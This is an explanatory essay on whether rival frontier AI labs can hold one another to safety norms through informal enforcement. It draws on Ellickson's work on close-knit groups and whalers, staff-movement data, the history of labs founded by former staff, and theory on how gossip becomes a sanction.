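# Personnel mobility and shared social networks among frontier AI labs

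## What does informal enforcement require of a community?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models whose general capability is at or near the best of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most prominent American ones. These companies are rivals, yet they hire from one small pool of researchers, who change employers often, leave to found competitors and keep seeing former colleagues. Economists call this movement between employers mobility. Can rival labs hold one another to rules of conduct that no regulator enforces, and do the ties between their staff make that easier or harder?

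On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was still considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". If no court will enforce a promise, somebody else has to notice when a signatory breaks it and be able to do something about it.

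A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow whether or not a law requires it. In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Rasmusen use the word only for regular behaviour that people feel some obligation to continue, and call regular behaviour without that feeling a convention. Suppose a lab has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities, but skips the test when a rival's launch is a week away. The lab has defected, meaning that it has broken a norm for its own gain while others keep to it. If researchers elsewhere hear of it and turn down the lab's job offers, they have imposed a sanction, which is a cost that others put on someone who broke a norm. Informal enforcement means keeping people or firms to a norm through private responses such as praise, blame or refusal to deal, without courts or regulators.

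### Ellickson's close-knit group

The best-known account of when informal enforcement works comes from Robert Ellickson, a professor of property law at Yale. In the early 1980s he went to Shasta County, California, to find out how cattle ranchers and their neighbours dealt with stray animals. His book *Order Without Law* (1991) reported that they mostly settled matters by norms of neighbourliness, whatever their legal rights. Ellickson attributed this to their community being what he called close-knit. *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book by the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson, quotes his definition of a close-knit group as one in which "informal power is broadly distributed among group members" and the information people need for informal control circulates easily among them. Ellickson's earlier definition, in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), adds that members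 have continuing relationships that give each of them "power and information sufficient to exercise informal social control".

Taken apart, the definition contains three requirements:

- Members learn of breaches.
- They can impose a cost on whoever committed one.
- They expect to deal with one another again, since a person who is leaving for good loses little by giving offence. (Put formally, future dealings have to be worth more than the gain from a single breach.)

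The 1989 article is about whalers, who are a closer parallel to AI labs than ranchers are. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, crews from rival ports and nations chased the same whales, and a whale that one ship had harpooned often ended up alongside another. Ellickson found no evidence that a trade association wrote rules for such cases, but the crews had rules anyway. In the Greenland fishery, a whale belonged to the boat whose line held it. Where crews hunted the faster and fiercer sperm whale, it tended to belong to the crew that harpooned it first, as long as that crew kept up the chase. American whalers settled these disputes without help from American courts for more than a century.

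Whalers could enforce norms informally, on Ellickson's account, because they were a close-knit community even though their ships were spread across the oceans. When ships met at sea, their officers held a "gam", a visit of several hours in which they traded news of whales and passed on letters. The home ports were few and small, so a captain who behaved badly at sea faced gossip on shore. Captains also moved between competitors, and by 1812 British whaling ships had been commanded by 149 people from Nantucket, the leading American whaling port of the previous century. The captains' social circle therefore included both the American and British fleets.

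The need for continuing relationships is clearest where those relationships broke down. All five reported American court cases over the ownership of whales at sea arose in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and four of them concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when American whaling was starting to decline. Ellickson suggests that the captains expected their last seasons soon and chose to break the whalers' norms. In two of the cases, both parties even sailed from the same port, New Bedford. Ellickson is tentative about this and also suggests another explanation: most of the whales in those waters were slow bowheads, and crews used to hunting sperm whales may have had trouble going back to the older rule. Five cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

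The theory allows a close-knit group to rely partly on law. Yngvesson quotes Ellickson's view that such a group always has some foundational rules from outside, legal or otherwise, that secure its members' basic rights. Contract and property law give AI labs many such rules. A group's norms may also benefit its members without benefiting anyone else. The whalers' rules rewarded skilled hunting and made disputes easy to settle, but under these rules the whalers also depleted one fishery after another. Close-knit AI labs could likewise be very good at enforcing norms that benefit the labs but not outsiders.

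Yngvesson doubts that Shasta County fitted the definition of a close-knit group. It is unclear who belonged to the group, since Ellickson seems at times to include even the motorists who ran into cattle on the highway. Power was also uneven, because the ranchers had long-standing ties to county officials and a legislature that had historically favoured them, while the newer residents on small plots had neither. The evidence that gossip kept people in line consisted largely of residents remarking that everyone gossips. All of these objections apply to AI too. Anyone who calls the frontier labs a close-knit group first has to say whether its members are the researchers or the companies.

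### Norms on people and norms on companies

Some norms apply to individuals, such as the rule that engineers who change jobs should not take files with them. Others apply to companies, such as the rule that a lab should test a model before releasing it. The two kinds are easy to confuse because the same researchers are involved in both.

A whaling captain decided whether to respect another crew's harpoon, and his own reputation in port suffered if he did not. At a frontier lab, executives and boards decide when to release a model, while researchers know whether the company ran its tests and can tell friends at other labs, leave, or refuse to join. Researchers can therefore spread information about companies and sometimes enforce norms against them, but they do not make most company decisions. They could meet all three of Ellickson's requirements among themselves while the companies that employ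 them meet none. The shame engineers would feel at cheating one another puts little pressure on a lab unless it somehow reaches the people who set the release date.

It is hard to judge how much informal enforcement by researchers influences AI companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers so scarce that pay packages for the most sought-after have run into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and employers that largely let them criticise rivals and company strategy in public. OpenAI staff say they helped turn the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and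 people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI. These pressures came at the same time, and Curi's reporting does not separate their effects.

Companies also enforce norms on their employees. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI, whose workforce had been pressing it to follow certain norms, announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

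### Which norms?

Informal enforcement requires norms to enforce, and the labs are far from agreeing on what they are. Five candidates show the range.

- *Labs should publish a safety framework and keep to it.* A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Publication is already law in parts of the United States. California's SB 53 has required it of large developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The companies still write the contents, which leaves room for a norm about what a decent framework contains.

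- *Labs should test models before release and let outsiders check the work.* The companies agree on this in outline. Independent audits are part of the White House accord, although Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The open point is how much the outsiders get to see. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing as chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators without waiting for a law.

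- *Labs should share safety findings with their rivals.* Here there is a practice, and it is less clear that there is a norm. Anthropic's strategy, as Amodei describes it, relies on publishing safety techniques that competitors can then adopt. By McAdams and Rasmusen's test that could still be a mere convention. It becomes a norm once people in the field think that a lab which sat on a useful finding has done something wrong, and how many of them think so is unsettled.

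- *Labs should not mine recruits for a former employer's secrets.* The core of this is law. A trade secret is valuable confidential information that the law protects as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a lab that coaxes one out of a new hire risks a lawsuit. The edges are contested, because a good researcher's general skill and a former employer's confidential methods sit in the same head.

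- *Labs should slow down together.* This one is openly contested. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. More than 1,000 people backed a "pacing the frontier" petition, Curi reports. The White House, in the same month, wanted the companies to press ahead.

The whaling precedent is also least encouraging for pacing. Whalers never developed a norm that limited the catch, and Ellickson gives two reasons why this might have been rational. First, a quota requires expert knowledge of whale breeding and worldwide monitoring of catches, both of which a formal organisation would probably provide better than diffuse social pressure could. Second, the New Englanders may have feared that any whales they spared would go to newcomers from ports beyond their control.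 In his second essay, Amodei rejects a full halt partly because of a similar worry, that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks for legislation on pacing rather than relying on labs to care about each other's good opinion.

### Two views of what mobility does

Hardly anyone disputes that people who change labs bring a great deal with them, but there is disagreement about which parts of it matter. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the network of people across the frontier labs as small and dense, and treats moves within it as transfers of knowledge.

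On one view, these networks matter mainly because they spread reputations. Amodei, describing this from the employer's side, says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and likens it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody directs it and people therefore underestimate its very strong effects. Amodei grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and sees the pull of talent as one way to counteract it. An OpenAI investor put the point more bluntly to Curi, saying chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace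 regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. For people who hold this view, a community in which everyone has worked with everyone's colleagues is what Ellickson's theory calls for, because word of bad conduct gets around and hurts companies that depend on scarce people.

On the other view, the important thing people carry between labs is technique. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese labour market from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), argues that companies appear to own the technology but the real owners are a few dozen core staff. Rivals bid for the "recipe", meaning how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to take, and which tricks matter. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which is hard to write down, so the quickest way to get it is to hire someone who has it. The article compares the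 labs to restaurants. A restaurant looks unbeatable while only a handful of cooks know its dish, but when a star cook leaves, the recipe spreads, no restaurant keeps its lead for long, and the standard rises everywhere. Some candidates describe their team's methods to a competitor in the job interview, so the recipe may spread even before they start a new job.

People who hold this second view often add that constant movement gradually weakens attachment to any norm. A dinner described in the same article illustrates this. Colleagues guessed that a young researcher had got a 50 per cent raise by moving to a bigger company. The salary had in fact tripled, from one million yuan to three million, and before the meal was over everyone at the table had revised the salary they thought they could get. On this view, someone in that position is thinking about the next offer and has little reason to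 adopt the present employer's scruples, let alone police a rival that may be the next employer.

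## How closely do people tie the frontier labs together?

Both views assume that many people at the frontier labs have worked with one another. Examples are easy to find because newspapers report senior departures, but they are weak evidence of how common such moves are. Counts of job changes, which can be drawn from the employers many people list on public profiles, are better evidence. Company foundings are also easy to trace. The evidence on friendships, shared houses and parties, which may matter most for gossip, is almost entirely anecdotal.

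### Job changes

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives, interns or anyone in a non-technical or customer-facing job. The true number is probably higher because some researchers keep no public profile. Zeki would also have missed some of the best-known people to change labs, who were executives.

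Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join a lab for each person who leaves.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023), about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

The middle column reflects how fast a lab is hiring as well as how loyal its staff are. Arrivals minus departures equals growth, so if a lab grows by a fraction g in a year and has r arrivals per departure, its departures that year equal g / (r − 1) of its starting staff. For OpenAI that is 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21 per cent a year, and for Anthropic it is 1.52 / 21, or about 7 per cent. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover only 2025. On this estimate, Anthropic's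 researchers leave about a third as often as OpenAI's, and the rest of the gap between their ratios of 22 and 5.7 comes from Anthropic's faster hiring.

Zeki also looked at where people went, which measures the ties between labs more directly. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months, 60 per cent went to three rivals, with 25 per cent joining Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. These figures are given without the number of departures, so they can't be used to calculate how many people moved between the labs.

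The leavers were slightly more likely than the new arrivals to specialise in language models or in multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text (19.2 per cent against 15.6 per cent). The labs compete over these kinds of model. DeepMind still gained specialists in them overall, because it was hiring about two people for each one who left and needed only 1.23 to replace the specialists it lost. Zeki nevertheless describes the difference as a net loss for DeepMind in that field.

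An older dataset from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, shows which way people were moving between particular labs. Nolan (2025) summarised it in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent.

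The outsiders who know a lab best are usually its former employees. Many people who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind are now at Anthropic, so Anthropic's staff can learn a good deal about how those two labs behave. Relatively few people have gone the other way, so researchers elsewhere have fewer first-hand sources on Anthropic. Information still travels in both directions because people who move keep their old friends, but probably not in equal amounts.

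People sometimes move quickly from Anthropic to a rival lab. Cat Wu joined Anthropic in the summer of 2024 and led product work on its coding tool, Claude Code. Wu's last working day was 30 October 2026. By 5 November, OpenAI had confirmed that Wu would run product management for its core products, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI*.

The most prominent moves of the year were out of Google. In June, Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* observes that one or two such hires can attract others. Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper to Anthropic.

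The AlphaFold group illustrates how many working relationships now cross company lines. The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 29 authors, and by Zeki's count 13 of them have since left DeepMind. Of the 406 possible pairs among the 29, 208, or just over half, now have one person at DeepMind and one elsewhere. Some of the 13 may have moved only to Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, so some of these pairs may still be within the same corporate group. The 13 also make 78 pairs among themselves, and some of those may be split between companies too. The author list doesn't show who is still in touch, but these people spent a long time working on the same hard problem.

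### How AI work compares with other work

Zeki's figures cover only AI companies, so they cannot show whether AI researchers move in a tighter circle than other people do. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison group, drawn from a database of roughly 535 million employment records. It looks at job changes between stock-market-listed companies headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia). It classes a move as AI if the title or description of the job the person left contains any of 213 AI-related terms, and as non-AI otherwise. It then maps the two groups of moves as separate networks for each year from 2010 to 2022, stopping there because the database covers later job changes less well.

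AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8 per cent of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 per cent in 2022. In other work, the top tenth's share stayed near 83 per cent throughout. The gap had narrowed by 2022, but AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring.

Past success at hiring helped more in AI than elsewhere. Li and colleagues modelled a company's chance of making the next hire as proportional to k^α, where k is the number of people it has already hired. If α equals 1, a company with ten times the past hires gets ten times the new ones. They estimated α at 1.046 for AI work in the United States, which would give that company about eleven times the new hires, and at 0.965 for other American work, which would give it about nine times. The difference is small in any one year but compounds over time.

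Central companies also lost their place roughly three to four times as fast in the AI network as in the non-AI network. The researchers ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a high score to companies that hire from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 27.4 per cent of the AI core dropped out each year, against 9.5 per cent of the non-AI core. The figures were 33.1 and 9.0 per cent in Europe, and 68.0 and 20.2 per cent in Southeast Asia.

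A firm that everyone wanted to join one year might exchange few staff with the other labs a few years later. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that companies will behave well because they expect to deal with one another for decades. People may well have stayed in the network longer than companies kept their positions in it, which is another reason to keep norms for people separate from norms for companies.

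The American network was also less close-knit than one might expect. The best-connected of its 2,255 companies exchanged AI workers with 711 others, but most companies had only a few partners, and the partners of the biggest hubs exchanged relatively few people with one another. In such a network, much of the news passes through people who have worked at a hub.

These findings apply only loosely to frontier labs. The analysis stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats all of Alphabet as one firm, so it does not count moves between Google's AI groups. Its definition of AI work is so broad that JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies, alongside Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. The study is good evidence that AI employers were rising and falling quickly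 even before the present scramble for researchers, but it does not show that the frontier labs themselves form a dense network.

### Labs founded by one another's staff

The case for a dense network is strongest among founders. Most of today's well-known labs are spin-offs, set up by people who left another of these labs. Fletcher and Khan drew a graph that connects about 60 people in leading roles with about 40 organisations, through jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the centre, with more arrivals and departures than any other organisation. The graph works well for tracing who founded what, but it cannot show how connected an ordinary engineer is, because Fletcher and Khan chose people for their prominence, and prominent people attract job offers.

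Most of the personnel ties between the labs trace back to Google. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, to co-found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei followed from the same group in 2016. Between December 2020 and February 2021, Amodei and at least seven senior colleagues left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 with engineers including Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, then set up Thinking Machines Lab with a group that had done much of the later-stage training of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. The company had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before Murati announced it in February 2025, according to sources cited by Nolan.

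The founders of the two most recent companies in this line came directly from Google. David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, which builds AI systems to automate research.

| Company | Launched | Founders came from | Later traffic with the older labs |
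|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google Brain, among others | Staff left to found four of the companies below |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Hires heavily from OpenAI and DeepMind |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, DeepMind | One co-founder went back to OpenAI in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, among others | One co-founder left for Meta in 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | Several founders went back to OpenAI, one left for Meta |
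| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | Google invested |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Alphabet invested |

France's Mistral AI is a partial exception to the pattern. Its three founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Fletcher and Khan think it came out of a somewhat different research tradition that is less focused on making models larger.

People in this network rarely stay at one lab for long, and some return to labs they have left. The founders of Anthropic had spent between two and four years at OpenAI, and the founders of Thinking Machines an average of three to four. In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Murati had reportedly told staff that the company dismissed Zoph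 for unethical conduct. By June Zoph was leaving OpenAI again. A few weeks later a fourth founder, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI too (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*).

These returns bear on Ellickson's third requirement, that members expect to deal with one another again. Researchers who leave a lab may want a job there two years later or find their old manager running their new lab. That gives them a reason to behave decently when they leave and to keep quiet about what they saw.

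The old employer sometimes becomes a part-owner of the new company. Google invested in Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion first funding round, Quartz (2026) reported, and the law firm Ashurst has described advising Google on the deal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that Alphabet and more than 200 individuals joined the $1.2 billion round Discovery Loop announced on 2 December. One of those individuals was Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who founded a rival start-up, AMI Labs. Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund. So the founders of two competing companies have a financial interest in each other's ventures, and Google has one in the companies that its senior researchers left to build. People with such stakes will hear a lot about one another's work and have less to gain from criticising it in public.

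### Licence-and-hire deals

Some founders return to a large company with their teams. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large company pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires the founders and some of the staff, but does not buy the start-up, which continues with the remaining staff. Because the start-up is not sold, the deal may avoid the competition review that a takeover can trigger. Journalists often call such a deal an "acqui-hire", though the term also covers ordinary takeovers made to get the staff.

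Noam Shazeer co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in August 2024 when Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought over Shazeer and part of the team. Less than two years later, Shazeer was at OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani, another co-author, also left Google in 2021, co-founded Adept and then Essential AI, and joined Nvidia in 2026 when the chip company hired Essential AI's team.

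These deals affect the network differently from ordinary hiring because people arrive in groups. Colleagues who trust one another keep working together, and their new employer gains all their outside contacts at once. When only part of a team leaves, as at Character.AI, the people who moved still have close former colleagues at the old company. But Shazeer stayed less than two years after the $2 billion deal, so companies that buy teams for their relationships should not count on keeping the team or the relationships.

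### Houses, parties and shared investors

Unlike these professional ties, most social ties leave no records. The best description of them in San Francisco is *AI Techies!*, one observer's account from early in the generative AI boom, published on the economics blog Noahpinion. It describes a few neighbourhoods in the centre of the city, nicknamed "Cerebral Valley", where young people in and around the AI industry lived in group houses, worked in shared spaces and went to one another's parties. People in this scene shared ideas and know-how, found jobs, formed companies, invested in one another's ventures and tended to date one another.

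The blog's author estimates the scene at a few thousand people at most. One house tried to admit only AI researchers and founders who had already sold a company, but gave up because too few such people were young enough to want to live in a group house. The scene still seems to have been quite closed to outsiders. The author saw people in it mix much less with artists, musicians and working-class San Franciscans than earlier generations of tech workers had, and attributed this to how much time they spent networking.

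If the description is right, gossip would have spread easily in such a place, because people who share a kitchen find out who has quit and why. They would also have shared many beliefs, since people in the scene typically worried about dangerous AI and thought designers must make AI friendly to humans. Some belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them regard AI as a grave risk. Shared beliefs make it easier to agree on what counts as bad conduct. The author is sceptical of how deep these beliefs went, though, and suggests that they helped give people a sense of purpose whether or not they were true. The author also notes that anyone at a party might turn out to be the person who funds your next company, which could discourage people from criticising one another.

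None of this establishes that staff of rival frontier labs live together or meet often. The scene included many young founders, junior investors and hangers-on, and the blog gives no count of members who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The blog is also years old. Conference attendee lists are also hard to use as evidence, because they show only that people were in the same building. A proper measure would require a survey asking employees of each lab which people at other labs they regularly talk to. Without one, claims that the whole field knows each other socially rest on impressions, which tend to come from its most sociable members.

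Friendship does appear in accounts of people founding companies. Discovery Loop tells applicants that its four founders share a history of "deep friendship" and decades of working together. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that an unusually large number of DeepMind researchers were setting up their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Friendships within one company thus became ties between two when some of the friends left. Social ties between labs may well usually form this way, more so than through parties, but nobody has counted these ties either.

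Shared investors are better documented, because companies announce their funding. The venture capital firm Lightspeed backed both Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop. Nvidia backed Ineffable Intelligence and Thinking Machines, and also supplies computing hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios describes frontier AI as one tightly connected ecosystem, in which companies invest in their rivals, buy services from them and rely on the same cloud providers. An investor or supplier that deals with several labs can compare them. But a shared investor doesn't show that researchers at different labs are friends, and most researchers never meet their employer's shareholders.

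Ties through a supplier can also break suddenly. Scale AI, which prepares training data, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. In June 2025 its co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer as part of a deal between the two companies. Fletcher and Khan write that the other labs then cut ties with Scale because it had become part of a direct competitor.

### Where the network ends

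In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49 per cent of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Researchers in London who wanted to work on the most capable models had one obvious employer, so they had few friends at rival labs. By 2025–26 DeepMind's share had fallen to 18.6 per cent, with Mistral and Anthropic gaining the most. This has probably made the European part of the network more connected, because the same pool of researchers is now spread across several companies.

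Distance and contracts still slow the spread of information between labs. Staff in London are too far away to regularly attend parties in San Francisco. DeepMind has also reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses, which bar a former employee from working for a rival for a time. Nolan put the period at six to twelve months on full pay. A researcher who waits a year before joining a rival arrives with outdated knowledge of DeepMind's work.

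The boundary with China is much harder to cross. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built competitive models, but Kahn and Goldman write that they do not compete for the same pool of people. They give no figures, and Li and colleagues' data cannot settle the matter, because China is not one of their three markets and they left out moves between markets. The claim fits the Wallstreetcn report, which described an equally frantic contest for researchers among companies inside China. China may well have a second network, with its own gossip and reputations. A reputation among former colleagues in California has no obvious way to reach the managers of a lab in Hangzhou. This may not matter much for a norm on sharing safety research, since a lab can publish to the whole world, but it matters a great deal for a norm of slowing down together, because the labs that would have to slow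 down worry most about competitors that stay out.

The American labs also hire from the rest of the industry. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple is suing over OpenAI's recruiting. These hires bring skills and contacts, but most have never worked with anyone at Anthropic or DeepMind.

Rapid growth may loosen the network more than distance does. Anthropic's research staff has grown by an average of 152 per cent a year. At that rate, at least 60 per cent of the people there at the end of a year arrived during it. The figure is at least 49 per cent at OpenAI's average growth rate of 97 per cent, and at least 21 per cent at DeepMind's rate of 27 per cent. The real shares are higher because labs also hire to replace people who leave. Some newcomers come from rival labs and strengthen the ties between companies. Others come from universities or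 unrelated firms and at first know few people, even at their own lab.

Many new employees are not researchers. SignalFire (2026) compared staffing at six labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere) with staffing at twelve large technology companies and found that the labs increasingly resemble those companies. Human resources and recruiting account for 9.2 per cent of the labs' staff, finance for 5.1 per cent and lawyers for 2.3 per cent, all higher shares than at the large companies. A salesperson at one lab would probably never hear that another lab had skipped a safety test.

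The number of people also matters. A researcher who knew 200 people across the ten companies in Zeki's data would know about 1 per cent of them. Gossip can still pass through a chain of acquaintances, but each person further along the chain is less able to judge whether it is true. If there is a close-knit group in Ellickson's sense at the frontier labs, it is more likely to consist of people who worked together at Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI in the early years than of the thousands who have joined since. Many of those early colleagues now run competing companies.

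## How does gossip become a sanction, and what does job-changing do to it?

Gossip is evaluative talk about someone who is absent, here a researcher or a lab. It hurts its target only if it leads to community enforcement, in which people who suffered no harm themselves punish an offender because of what they heard. Suppose an engineer coaxes a new colleague into handing over a former employer's confidential files. For the engineer to be punished, someone has to notice and tell others, who then have to believe the story and treat the engineer worse, perhaps by refusing a recommendation or declining to join the team. All four steps have to succeed, so if each did so 70 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the engineer would be punished only 24 per cent of the time.

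### Where the chain breaks

Bad conduct is hard to notice when it looks like good conduct. From outside, for example, a rushed safety test resembles a thorough one. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied this problem using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In their model, members of a large population play the game and sometimes misread what a partner did. As misreadings become more common, or cheating more profitable, the community loses the benefits of cooperation faster than two people who deal only with each other. Community enforcement therefore works best when little is at stake. A draft of the paper, *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, gives advice and job recommendations as examples.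 Researchers exchange plenty of both, but much more is at stake in the release date of a lab's most important model.

People who notice a breach may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, describes this problem at eBay, which used to let buyers and sellers rate each other. In 2006 and 2007, sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay switched to ratings of sellers only, probably to stop this retaliation. Researchers at rival labs face a similar risk, because the person they criticise may one day interview them for a job. Criticising one's own boss is risky too. Research summarised by Social Science Space in 2012 starts from the premise that employees who criticise a manager must trust their colleagues not to pass it on.

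Severe penalties can also discourage reporting. In several models Wolitzky reviews, the group shuns offenders permanently, and witnesses to a breach have no reason to report it honestly. If the group shuns offenders only for a while, witnesses can benefit from reporting honestly. Friends probably behave similarly. A researcher who thinks a story would end a former colleague's career may say nothing, but might tell it if the worst outcome were an awkward year.

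Whether listeners believe what they hear then depends on who passed it along. Wolitzky describes a study by Dean Karlan and colleagues of informal loans in two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru. The researchers asked residents who they spent the most time with and which friends had lent them money. Borrowers could get a loan from a stranger if a chain of acquaintances vouched for them, but the value of the chain depended largely on its weakest link. A warning probably loses force in the same way. If it reaches a lab through someone nobody there much trusts, it hardly helps that everyone else in the chain is trustworthy.

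Even listeners who believe the story have to give something up to act on it. In Karlan's model, Ann might default on a loan from Ben. If Carl values his relationship with Ann and has none with Ben, he loses nothing by staying on good terms with her, so a threat that he will cut her off is not credible. If Carl also values Ben's friendship, Ann has to make staying friends with her worthwhile for him. A lab that badly wants a star researcher is in Carl's first situation whenever it has no particular tie to the lab that the researcher wronged.

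Some field evidence suggests that people hold back from punishing members of other groups. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty read the minutes of school committees in rural western Kenya. Committees in ethnically mixed areas were less likely to press parents who had fallen behind on school fees, and schools there had less money. They argue that sanctions work within ethnic groups, where people share information and depend on one another, but fail between them. It is unknown whether company loyalties divide AI researchers in the same way, but any division between two labs should be weakest for people who have worked at both.

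### Closed circles and loose acquaintances

Carl's tie to Ben is an example of what the sociologist James Coleman called closure. A person's social circle is closed when the people in it also know one another. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) argues that closure helps a group maintain obligations and norms. AcaWiki's summary of the article adds that Coleman thought both were very hard to achieve without closure. This makes sense in a workplace, where five people who have each had one bad experience with the same manager won't know there is a pattern unless they talk to one another. Once they do, they can agree on what to do about it.

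Granovetter (1973) argues that news travels further through loose networks than through close-knit ones. If people tell a rumour only to their close friends, and those friends do the same, many of them will hear it two or three times, because close friends tend to share friends. If people also lose a little interest with each retelling, the rumour dies out within a few cliques. Weak ties, Granovetter's term for links between acquaintances, carry it much further because they connect circles that otherwise have little contact.

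Weak ties help a story spread, while closed circles help people act on it together. An engineer who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic turns a dozen daily colleagues into acquaintances at a rival company, and weak ties like these carry news between circles. The move also takes the engineer out of a closed circle that could have noticed misconduct and made it uncomfortable for the person responsible.

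The number of people who have made the same move also matters. Wolitzky notes that cooperation on a network typically requires everyone to remain connected if any one member is removed, since otherwise a single person can keep information from the rest. If one former employee is a lab's only source on a rival, that person decides what the lab hears. Twenty former employees are much harder to silence, and they can correct one another.

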